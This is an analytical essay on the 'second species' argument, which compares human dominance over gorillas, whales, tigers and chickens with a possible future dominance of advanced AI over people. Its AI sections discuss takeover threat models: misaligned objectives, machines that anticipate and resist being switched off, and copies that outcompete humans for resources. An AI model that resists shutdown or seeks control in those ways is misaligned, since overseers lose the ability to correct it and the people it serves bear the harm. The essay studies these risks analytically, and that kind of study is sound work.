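# Human dominance over other species, and whether human welfare could come to depend on the objectives of advanced AI

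## The argument and where it came from

People will largely decide whether wild gorillas still exist in a hundred years, even though an adult male gorilla is far stronger than any person. They decide it when they clear a forest for farms or mines, keep another as a park, or pay rangers to stop poachers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper on how evolutionary pressures might shape AI systems, goes further, claiming that the survival of gorillas and tigers "depends entirely upon us". "Entirely" is too strong, since disease also kills gorillas, but human decisions affect their survival far more than anything gorillas do for themselves.

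Over the past two decades several writers have argued that people could one day stand towards advanced AI as gorillas now stand towards people. If machines came to outdo people at planning, research and organisation, human wishes might stop prevailing, and how well people lived would then depend on what the machines were acting to bring about. The comparison is quick to state, and it skips several steps. Written out, the argument has five premises:

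1. Humans dominate other species because of their cognitive abilities.
2. The welfare of a dominated species depends on the objectives of the dominant one.
3. A dominant party can ruin a weaker one by competing with it for resources, without malice.
4. Advanced AI could come to dominate people.
5. Its objectives could give human welfare little or no weight while calling for resources that people need.

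One party dominates another when it usually gets its way wherever the two want to use the world in conflicting ways. Malice is wanting another to be harmed for the sake of the harm itself.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the living world, so biologists and historians can test them. Premises 4 and 5 are predictions about machines. Cognitive ability links the two groups, because if it gave people dominance over other species, machines with more of it could come to dominate people. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the value of general intelligence but still reports cognitive ability as the standard explanation of human dominance. The inference is weaker if people owe their dominance to something else, such as culture built up over generations.

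Premises 2 and 4 together imply that human welfare could come to depend on an AI's objectives, but not that people would fare badly. A gorilla in a guarded park depends on people just as much as one in a forest that loggers are about to cut down. The claim of harm comes from premises 3 and 5, so a reader can accept that people might lose control and still deny that they would be ruined, perhaps because the makers of AI will manage to give it objectives that favour people. Premises 4 and 5 also claim only that something could happen, not that it is likely.

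AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, an entry in the research group's wiki, gives a shorter version of the argument in three steps: cognitive ability explains human dominance; if a "species" with superior abilities appears, people will lose control over the future and the future will lose most of its value; AI will be that species. The second step combines two separate claims, about control and about value. People could lose control and still live well, and whether such a future has lost most of its value depends on how much self-government is worth.

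### Objectives, misalignment and advanced AI

An *objective* is what a person, institution or AI system acts to bring about, whether or not it has feelings about it. Having an objective doesn't require a brain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that the bacterium *E. coli* swims for longer when it senses rising glucose and tumbles more when glucose falls, so it tends to end up where the food is. Russell uses the same idea to define people and machines as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. The definition doesn't limit what those objectives are, so a very intelligent machine could aim at something that nobody wants.

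An AI system is *misaligned* when its objectives conflict with what its makers or people in general want. This can happen without any malfunction. Russell's example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers typically set it to maximise the probability that a user clicks, expecting it to find items that users like. But the software can also raise that probability by making users' views more extreme, because people with more extreme views click more predictably. Russell also blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, but his example doesn't depend on that far larger claim.

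He gave a more everyday example in an interview with Alex Woodson (2020) of the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. Engineers usually train image-recognition software to make as few errors as possible, which treats all errors as equally bad. This caused a problem for Google when its software labelled people as animals, an error that was no worse under that objective than mistaking one kind of terrier for another. With about 20,000 categories, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has ever written down how bad each would be.

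Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, adds a condition in *AGI safety from first principles*, his 2020 report on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He describes misaligned goals as aiming at outcomes that are undesirable by human standards and also trading off against human goals. The trade-off matters for premise 5 because a machine with a strange objective becomes a danger only when that objective calls for something people need.

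*Advanced AI* is AI that outperforms people at most of the tasks by which they control their surroundings, including planning, research and organisation. Outperforming people at one task is not enough. AI Impacts points out that calculators, which are better than anyone at arithmetic, do not dominate people. Bostrom uses a stricter standard for superintelligence, which he defines in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom.

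Premise 4 may not require that much. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete people. It could copy itself almost at once, whereas raising a human adult takes about twenty years, and it could think faster and work without rest. The argument depends on numbers and organisation as much as on intelligence, and it assumes that the copies have computers to run on, which at the start belong to people.

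### How the argument developed

The worry about objectives is older than the comparison with animals. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose, and cannot then interfere with it effectively, had better be sure the purpose is the right one. He had just seen a checkers program learn to play far better than its creator. Russell credits Wiener with spotting the flaw in the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it.

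Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described a physical means by which the harm could occur. He imagined an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its objective. Such an AI would neither hate people nor love them, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This scenario is the most extreme form of premise 3, and it depends heavily on nanotechnology. The comparison with animals does not require such advanced technology, because farming can destroy a species' habitat.

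The philosopher Nick Bostrom made dependence the centre of the argument. The Oxford Martin School's page on his *Superintelligence* (2014) summarises his reasoning. People owe their dominant position to cleverer brains, although other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. The fate of people would come to depend on the actions of a superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The publisher's description of the book uses "goals" instead of "actions", which is a useful change because the makers of such a machine might still influence its goals before they switch it on, while nobody could hope to check every action of a machine that thinks faster and better than its makers. Bostrom counts this chance to act first as humanity's one advantage.

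Bostrom doubts that people could simply switch off a superintelligent machine. AI Impacts quotes his 2015 argument that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason to do the same to humanity but failed, because people anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent machine would be even better at this. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists three conditions that must hold together for a disaster: the system resists shutdown, it matches the smartest human in every domain, and its goal conflicts with the preferences of almost everyone. This is a sensible way to set out the danger, since an AI that people can still switch off at will does not yet dominate them.

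Russell shifted the argument's focus to the species that creates a more intelligent one. In a passage from his 2019 book, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he recalls that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage around ten million years ago. Gorillas now have, he writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His *gorilla problem* is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Keeping autonomy is a demanding requirement, because people could lose it even to a machine that treated them well. Russell thinks people may be able to solve the problem, an opportunity the gorillas' ancestors did not have. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, and that therefore ask permission and let people switch them off.

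Ngo gave the argument its other common name, the *second species argument*. He wrote that more capable AI could leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He defended four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; the goals will be misaligned; and such AIs will gain control of humanity's future. His was the first of these statements of the argument to divide the comparison into claims that a critic could reject separately. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he was most confident that people will build such systems and least confident that the systems will be agents with large-scale goals, taking each claim as conditional on those before it. Much of premise 5 depends on the second claim, because a system without large-scale goals has little need for large-scale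 resources. Ngo also worried that he had relied too much on human psychology. Humans became dominant through a drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence, and a machine might be intelligent but lack that drive.

Some versions of the argument assume rivalry, whereas Yudkowsky's assumed indifference, which means giving another's welfare no weight for or against. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once predicted conflict, reasoning that two species would both want to be the dominant one. None of the five premises requires an AI to want dominance for its own sake. AI Frontiers reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use orangutans to illustrate this point. Most people bear orangutans no ill will and would, other things being equal, like them to thrive in the wild, but people destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land. This example is stronger than the one about atoms. The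 AI in the 2008 example cared nothing for people either way, whereas people do care a little about orangutans, and that is often not enough to stop them from destroying the habitat. Premise 5 therefore reads "little or no weight".

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, has been among the more careful critics of the comparison. Carlsmith (2024) reduced the second species argument to the premise that advanced AIs "would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and the conclusion "That's scary." He called this "very far from airtight logic" but liked it as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. He also regretted how much the picture leaves out, including the wonder and friendship people can find with other species. His example is a diver who spent most of a year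 visiting the same octopus, though he notes that the diver had little to fear from her.

He gives his reasons in an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that human control over other species has limits, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. He considers it more important that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution on purpose, while people will control many aspects of how they build AI. This last objection mainly weakens premise 5, because it gives people a chance to choose what a dominant machine would care about. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people can control the training process without controlling its result. Training adjusts billions of numbers according to how a system behaves, and nobody writes its objectives in directly. They point out that evolution rewarded ancestors who found energy-rich food, but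 produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. The disagreement is therefore about how much control developers have over a system's objectives, and settling it requires evidence about AI systems rather than gorillas.

How remote premise 4 is depends on how fast machines are improving, and even well-informed judgements about that go out of date quickly. In 2019 Russell thought AI beyond the human level needed several breakthroughs and was unlikely within a few years. Early in 2020 he told Woodson that machines still could not combine knowledge with learning, make decisions over long timescales or hold a real conversation, though he expected progress on language within the decade. In September 2025, a year ago, AI Frontiers described systems that drafted legal briefs, solved advanced mathematical problems and diagnosed illness at expert level, but had struggled with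 basic reasoning two years earlier.

Forecasts of technological progress have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Some experts thought no program would beat the best Go players before 2097, if ever, but AlphaGo beat them in 2016 and 2017. Russell often cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. The next day, Leo Szilard read a report of the remark and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But two AI booms also collapsed, one in the late 1960s and the other after the enthusiasm of the 1980s, when the machines proved less capable than their backers had hoped.

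## What human dominance is and what explains it

Premise 1 is that people dominate other species because of their cognitive ability. There is plenty of evidence that people dominate large animals, although the best-known figures measure something slightly different. The role of cognitive ability is more open to dispute, and the inference from people to AI depends on it.

### Prevailing in a conflict

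In premise 1, dominance covers conflicts over any use of the world. AI Impacts uses a narrower version, in which people tend to get the land when they and other animals want it for different uses. This version leaves out the sea, where whalers once killed most of the world's great whales.

A species can be numerous, or make up a large share of animal mass, without being dominant. Rodents and bats make up over 90% of mammals by number, according to Our World in Data, a website that explains research data, but they do not decide what happens to people. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts cattle at 38% of the total mass of mammals and people at 36%. Cattle are also an evolutionary success, if success means leaving many descendants, but people decide when most cattle breed and die.

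Bacteria, ants and rats are harder cases, because people neither outnumber them nor control them. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and its people about 0.06 billion. People can kill bacteria in some settings, for instance by chlorinating a city's water, but an antibiotic can stop working when a strain evolves resistance to it. Most bacteria live deep in rock or ocean mud and don't compete with people.

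Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. Builders destroy ant nests without noticing, but when the United States government set out in 1957 to eradicate the red imported fire ant from the southern states, it failed, and the ants kept spreading. People have had more success against rats on islands, though rats remain in cities such as New York and Paris. Helicopter crews spread poison bait over South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, between 2011 and 2015, and surveyors found no rats there in 2018.

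Human dominance is therefore strong over large animals that breed slowly, but patchy over small ones that breed fast and live almost anywhere. Premise 1 needs to be narrowed accordingly. This weakens the argument about AI only slightly, because people are large animals that breed slowly, although, like rats, they can live almost anywhere.

### What the usual measures count

Researchers measure human dominance indirectly because nobody records every conflict between people and animals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined weight of the world's mammals over time. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the total for wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

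Estimates of that fall differ. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a release from the lead researchers' own institute, gives 70%, from 200 million tonnes to 60 million. But adding its 1850 figure for marine mammals, 130 million tonnes, to Our World in Data's 50 million for wild land mammals gives a total of 180 million, and so a fall of two thirds. The abstract of *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* reports only a fall of "more than 2-fold", which is safer wording because the nineteenth-century data are so poor. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that people and livestock outweigh wild mammals by about ten to one, but the institute's figures give a ratio of about eighteen to one.

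The human part of the estimate is easy to check. About 7.95 billion people, at an average of 50 kilograms including children, weigh 398 million tonnes. For livestock, researchers multiply United Nations counts by typical weights in each region. The mass of wild mammals is much harder to estimate. In an earlier study of present-day mammals, Greenspoon's team had total population counts for only about 6% of land species and used a statistical model for the rest, although the counted species account for most of the mass.

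Santini and colleagues proposed working from local population densities instead. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated that calculation and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, with ten species making up about 85% of the total. They consider the population sizes used in the calculation unreasonably high. Even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, they and the 40 million tonnes of marine mammals would together weigh less than a tenth as much as people and livestock.

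The growth in human and livestock mass does not measure how much people took from wild mammals, because the total mass of land mammals also grew. Our World in Data puts that total at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, 250 million in 1850 and roughly 1,100 million today. People added to it by burning fossil fuels, making fertiliser and breeding crops that grow faster, so some of the food that supports today's livestock would not otherwise have grown. The prehistoric figure is uncertain, as *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out.

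Milo's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute has also multiplied each species' mass by the distance it travels in a year. By this measure, human movement is 40 times that of all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined, which Milo describes as revealing "the true balance of power on Earth". But the measure includes travel that gives people no power over other animals, such as football fans' flights to a World Cup.

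#### The share of plant growth

A better guide to conflict over resources is the share of plant growth that people appropriate. Ecologists start from *net primary production*, the plant matter that grows in a year after plants have met their own energy needs. Nearly all land animals live on it, directly or by eating something that does. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, took a model of how much would grow if people did not use the land, and compared it with farming and forestry statistics on a grid of cells about a kilometre across. They define appropriation as

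harvest + growth lost because people converted the land.

Harvest includes by-products and whatever people destroy while harvesting. In 2020, harvest came to 10,342 million tonnes of carbon and lost growth came to 1,385 million. The sum, 11,727 million, is 19% of the 62,348 million tonnes that would have grown without people.

The share was 68% on cropland but 15% on grazing land, and 36% in Europe but 13% in Central Asia and Russia. On cropland the "lost growth" was negative, because irrigated and fertilised crops grow more than wild vegetation would have.

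Older estimates are higher, partly because researchers count different things. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites one of about 33%. Some plant matter that ecologists count as appropriated also feeds other species, such as the soil organisms that live on roots and stubble. But Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025), in *Breaching planetary boundaries*, combined appropriation with a measure of ecological disruption and concluded that people have passed the local limit for a healthy ecosystem on 60% of the world's land.

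Much of the remaining 81% of plant growth is in places that nobody has yet wanted to farm or log, so it doesn't show that other species outcompeted humans for it. If people wanted the timber in a remote forest, the monkeys living there could do little to stop them.

#### Why the Living Planet Index is not a headcount

The October 2026 edition of the Zoological Society of London's *Living Planet Index* tracks 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species, where a population is one species in one area. These populations shrank by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. People, including headline writers, often misread such averages as meaning that most of the world's wildlife has gone.

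Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) explains the mistake with two real populations of black rhino.

| Population | 1980 | 2017 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 3,795 | 160 | 4% |
| Botswana | 30 | 50 | 167% |
| Both together | 3,825 | 210 | 5% |

The two countries together lost 95% of their rhinos, but the index shows a fall of 74% because it averages the shares remaining without weighting them by population size. It uses the geometric mean, which for two populations is the square root of the product of their shares, or √(0.04 × 1.67) ≈ 0.26.

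The average understates the loss in this example, but it can also overstate a loss. If one population stays at 10,000 animals while another falls from 100 to 7, fewer than 1% of the animals are lost, but the average fall is again about 74% because both populations count equally. The published index gives some regions and groups of species more weight than others, but this weighting does not make it a count of animals.

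About half of the populations monitored in the Living Planet Index are stable or growing. The index still shows an average decline of 73% because the falls are much steeper than the rises. The average also depends on which populations researchers include. Our World in Data reports that the decline shrinks to 64% without the most extreme tenth of populations, and to 40% without those with under ten years of data. The index covers no insects and only 3% of amphibian and reptile species. Changes between editions can also mislead. According to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024), the average decline grew from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in 2024 mainly because the compilers added populations and dropped non-native species.

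A species' population can grow while humans remain dominant over it. Wild tigers, for example, increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to roughly 5,700 in 2025 because people chose to protect them.

### Individual intelligence or shared culture

The simplest explanation of human dominance, that individual people are much cleverer than individual animals, does not fit its timing well. People have had brains of about the modern size for most of the past 300,000 years, but the mass of people and their livestock grew rapidly only after the invention of farming, and most of the growth came after 1850. Brains have not improved since 1850, but people have gained more knowledge and better tools, and more of them work together.

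This doesn't explain why people, and not chimpanzees, began to build up such a stock. Esther Herrmann and colleagues investigated this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half, who could talk but had not yet been to school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching.

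On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees did better than children at using a stick to reach something. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third. The gap was widest in copying a solution that somebody had just demonstrated. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children start with a special ability to learn from other people and acquire much of their other intelligence that way, rather than starting with more intelligence of every kind.

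Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the testers were human, which may have helped the children specifically on the social tasks. The children's age also limits what the tests can show. Adults reason about physical causes far better than any chimpanzee, but tests on toddlers cannot show how much of that later advantage comes from teaching and how much from further brain growth.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He collects stories of capable explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The Yandruwandha people there ate the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, which contain an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers copied them but left out some of the steps that remove the enzyme. Both men died,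 probably partly because of this, while their companion John King survived with the Yandruwandha. The method had taken generations to develop, and people could use it without understanding the chemistry.

Henrich had set out the general idea in a mathematical model in 2004. Suppose that everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread β, and occasionally someone surpasses the original. That is likelier when more people are trying. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

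Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A large group gains skill and a small one gradually loses it, even if the members of the large group are no cleverer. The group size at which skill holds steady is about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if α is nine times β.

Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped making some kinds of tools after rising seas cut them off from the mainland. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record does not support such a link between population size and technology. Their criticism is about how much population size matters and does not refute Henrich's broader point about inherited knowledge.

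The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more useful. A tracker who infers from a print where an animal went is reasoning, even if other people taught him how to read prints. Someone also has to invent the improvements that others copy. This seems right, so intelligence and culture should not be treated as competing explanations. Intelligence let people start accumulating knowledge, and that accumulation explains most of their dominance over other species.

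Cooperation gives a species much less power over others if each generation cannot build on the inventions of the last. Ants work together in colonies of up to millions, but a colony does not pass on inventions for the next one to improve. People also cooperate with strangers and reorganise themselves for new purposes, which is how a government can decide to rid an island of rats.

### Elephants, moths and calculators

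AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to dominate them. This is partly because elephants and moths seldom want the same things, so they rarely come into conflict. But if dominance increased steadily with intelligence, the more intelligent of two competing species should usually prevail, and biologists have found no such general rule. Humans are the only clear case of intelligence bringing dominance. The evidence therefore fits a threshold better than a steady increase, with intelligence making little difference to dominance until one species could accumulate knowledge. A single case also gives little support for predictions about what would happen above the human level, where there may be another threshold or none.

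AI Impacts' other example, the calculator, has no objective of its own to pursue in a conflict. Its skill at arithmetic also shows that "more intelligent" is too vague a phrase for premise 1. People prevail over other species by learning from one another, planning, inventing tools and organising large groups, so those are the abilities that matter.

### Whether the cultural explanation carries over to AI

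If dominance comes from accumulated knowledge, a single brilliant machine on its own is less frightening than the comparison with gorillas suggests. Much like Burke at Cooper Creek, it would lack accumulated knowledge that it needed. It could not work out everything it needed to know by reasoning alone, because people learned much of what they know by trying things and waiting to see what happened.

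Developers train AI systems on an enormous quantity of human writing, so the systems start with much of the knowledge that people built up over thousands of years. Gorillas have no way to acquire this knowledge. Writing does not capture all of it, because people never write down many practical skills, and a system that can describe a job may not be able to do it.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn more easily than people can. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* lists duplication and cultural learning among the ways AI could surpass the human level. In Henrich's model, the main obstacle to improvement is α, the skill lost in copying. An engineer can copy a trained network exactly, which removes that loss. But exact copying also removes the variation, β, and when both are zero the average skill does not change. A million identical copies can do a lot of work, but they improve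 only if they try different things and something selects what worked.

Engineers already do this in training. They run many copies of a network on different data, average the resulting adjustments, and apply the average to every copy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them learned it. The method shares lessons quickly once the data exist, but it doesn't shorten a drug trial or a growing season. It would therefore speed up mathematics and programming more than farming or medicine.

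The cultural explanation therefore makes it less plausible that a single clever machine would become dominant, and more plausible that a large population of machines that learn from each other would. It also suggests that cooperation matters, and identical copies of a machine would not automatically cooperate. Copies with different tasks may get in each other's way, and any weakness they share will lead them all to make the same mistake.

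People also have an advantage that gorillas lack, since knowledge can pass from machines to people as well as from people to machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories, as players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Although players still lose to the programs, they could learn from them because they could study the moves and test them on a board.

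## How the welfare of other species depends on human objectives

Humans get their way in conflicts with other animals, but this dominance alone doesn't determine how the animals fare, because people sometimes want them to do well. Premise 2 is that the welfare of a dominated species depends on what the dominant species is trying to achieve.

### A test for dependence

One party depends on another if its welfare varies more with the other's objectives than with anything it can do itself. To apply this to an animal, we can compare two hypothetical changes. In the first, the human objective changes while the animal's own efforts stay the same. In the second, the human objective stays the same, but the animal forages, hides, fights and breeds as well as its kind ever does. The animal depends on people if the first change would affect its welfare more than the second.

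The test considers only objectives that people might realistically adopt. A government that wanted to kill every seagull in its territory could probably kill most of them, but no government is likely to want that, so the possibility has little bearing on how seagulls will fare. The test also excludes causes that neither humans nor the other species chose. Magdalena Bermejo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that Ebola had killed about 5,000 gorillas in and around one sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. Gorillas can do nothing about Ebola, so these losses do not show that gorillas control their own fate.

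Conservation biologists already use a narrower version of this test. *A global indicator of species recovery* (Akçakaya, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that is 100% for a species that is thriving and playing its ecological role throughout its natural range, and 0% for one that is extinct in the wild. A species' "conservation dependence" is the expected change in that score over about ten years if all conservation stopped today. For 165 species, the average score was 45% in 2020. Assessors expected it to rise to 57% by 2030 if conservation continued as planned, and to fall to 26% if it stopped.

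Akçakaya and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration, because the 165 species are not a representative sample. The forecasts also rely partly on judgement. *Evaluating past and future contributions of conservation programs to species recovery* lists expert opinion among the usual evidence for such scenarios, along with status reports, population trends and modelling. The measure also considers only what would happen if human help were removed. If loggers were wiping out a frog that nobody protected, its conservation dependence would be zero, although its survival would depend entirely on the loggers. The definition of dependence used here counts harmful objectives as well as helpful ones.

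"Fate" also covers four things that can move in opposite directions: whether the species survives, how many animals there are, and each animal's welfare and autonomy. Welfare here means how much of its life an animal spends in pain, hunger or fear. Autonomy means how far it directs its own life, including where it goes and which mate it takes.

### Gorillas

Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas are both subspecies of the eastern gorilla and live in neighbouring parts of central Africa. *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), a release from Senckenberg, the German institute whose researcher led the assessment, reports more than 1,000 mountain gorillas, up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s. Grauer's gorillas have declined by roughly 60% in about twenty years, and fewer than 7,000 remain. The mountain gorillas may still be increasing. A Ugandan official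 told Xinhua that early results from a new census show growth, though the last complete figure is still 1,063 (*Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues (2016), in *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, trace the losses of Grauer's gorillas to the wars that followed the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Militias and miners set up camps deep in the forests of the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo and hunted for food. They preferred large animals, which provide more meat, and gorillas are easy to track and shoot because they travel in groups on the ground. Congolese law protected the gorillas throughout, but their fate depended on the objectives of the armed people in the forest, who wanted minerals and food.

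A comparison within a single forest is better evidence, because two subspecies in different forests could differ for other reasons. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) makes such a comparison using records from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole forest, and by the end of the period they were removing more than 1,500 snares a year. Some groups of gorillas had become used to people through research and tourism. Staff eventually guarded each of these groups throughout the day, and vets treated the animals for snare wounds, lung infections and other life-threatening conditions.

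The guarded gorillas increased by 4.1% a year while the others declined by 0.7% a year. Both rates are adjusted for animals that moved between the two sets. At those rates, 100 guarded gorillas would become about 223 in twenty years, and 100 of the others would become about 87.

Robbins and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap came from the vets. If every gorilla that the vets treated had died instead, the guarded groups would have grown by only 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore explains at most

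(4.1 − 2.2) / (4.1 + 0.7) ≈ 40%

of the difference. They attribute the rest mainly to guards keeping poachers away. Food density varied more than fifteenfold between the guarded groups' ranges, and group size from 2 to 65, but neither had a significant effect on how well females reproduced. This comes close to the other half of the test, because it suggests that the gorillas' own circumstances mattered much less than what people did.

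People chose which groups to accustom to visitors, so the study was not a randomised experiment. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns*, a later paper on gorilla parasites, confirms that almost all the growth came from the guarded groups but suggests that differences in vegetation may also have contributed.

The highland sector of Kahuzi-Biega National Park in Congo lost half its gorillas in the 1990s, when fighting disrupted the patrols. After protection improved, the number of nests that surveyors found per kilometre rose by 47% between 2000 and 2014, according to Plumptre and colleagues. More recently, the Gorilla Journal reports that an armed group has occupied the park and shut the rangers out, and that the forest is disappearing at an alarming rate.

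Protection has been less clearly good for the welfare of individual gorillas. *Violent encounters between social units* (2020), by Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues, examined fifty years of records from part of the Virunga population. After the number of groups in the area jumped in 2007, violent encounters tripled in frequency and infanticide increased fivefold. Population growth halved between 2000 and 2017, and the rise in infanticide explains 57% of that slowdown. People had decided to keep the gorillas alive, but also how much land to leave them. Caillaud told UC Davis, for *Gorilla family feuds*, that the population had been growing for almost 40 years while its habitat had not.

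### Whales and tigers

Robert Rocha and colleagues estimated in 2014 that industrial whalers killed almost 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century. The whalers wanted oil, and later meat. Kerosene had replaced whale oil in most lamps well before 1900, but this didn't save the whales, because chemists then learned to harden the oil for use in margarine. Catches peaked in the 1960s. By the time the International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, few whales were left to keep the business profitable, and much of the public had turned against whaling.

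Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic recovered almost completely because people stopped hunting them. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that whalers had reduced the population from about 27,000 to 450 by the 1950s, and that it had since grown back to about 25,000.

Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to 360 by 1973, and had reached only 1,700 by 1996. A change in human objectives can save a species, but its numbers may not recover within the lifetime of anyone alive when the change is made.

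Whaling nations agreed to protect right whales in the 1930s, but fewer than 400 are left in the North Atlantic, and ships and fishing ropes keep killing them. Although hardly anyone wants these whales dead, their survival still depends on whether people will accept slower ships and different fishing gear to protect them.

Policy on tigers changed more recently. El Espectador's *La nueva fotografía de la biodiversidad global* reports that tiger numbers roughly halved in the decade before 2010, mainly because of deforestation and the illegal trade in tiger parts. Governments then agreed on joint recovery plans. They trained rangers, enlarged protected areas, pursued smugglers across borders and tried to reduce demand for tiger products. After these changes, the number of tigers rose from about 3,200 to 5,700 by 2025.

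The true increase is probably smaller, because counting has improved too. When the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) raised its own estimate by 40% in 2022, it attributed the change to better monitoring and described the population as stable or increasing. Totals still differ, and *World Tiger Day* (Peoples' Review, 2026) gives about 5,500.

The differences between countries are harder to explain by counting methods, and tigers hunt and breed in much the same way in Nepal, India and Cambodia. Nepal recorded 121 tigers in 2009 and 355 in 2022. *Global wildlife populations decline by 73%, but India records conservation gains* (Basu, 2026) reports that India's tigers, rhinos and lions are also increasing. In Cambodia, where hunters set huge numbers of snares, no camera has photographed a wild tiger since 2007.

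The number of tigers also doesn't show how well they live. Campaigners estimate that more than 8,000 tigers live in captivity in China and Southeast Asia, many on farms that supply the trade in skins and bones. Counting them would more than double the total, but how they live and when they die depend on what suits the trade.

### Chickens

Measured by population alone, chickens are even more successful than cattle. About 27 billion are alive at any time, and people slaughter more than 70 billion a year.

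People have bred chickens to produce meat and eggs cheaply. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised three strains of meat chicken with the same feed and housing. One strain had not been selectively bred since 1957, another had not been since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At eight weeks, the birds weighed an average of 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms, respectively. Since the strains were raised in the same conditions, breeding accounts for the difference.

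Fast growth can make it hard for a bird to walk. In 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 British meat chickens at an average age of 40 days. Almost 28% walked poorly, and 3% could hardly walk at all. The farmers lamed their birds unintentionally by selecting for weight and efficient use of feed, and they cared about healthy legs only to the extent that lameness cost them money.

When people gave more weight to the welfare of laying hens, some conditions changed quickly. The European Union banned barren cages from 2012. In cages that are still legal, each hen must have at least 750 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of office paper, as well as a nest and a perch. The hens could not have obtained this small improvement themselves.

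Chickens thus show that a species can depend completely on people, be useful to them and grow greatly in number while most of its members live badly. If people stopped eating chicken, most of these birds would never hatch. That would be a loss for chickens only if a short life with a good deal of pain is better than no life, which philosophers dispute. An argument about human welfare can leave that question open, because it relies only on the fact that a species can be numerous without its members living well.

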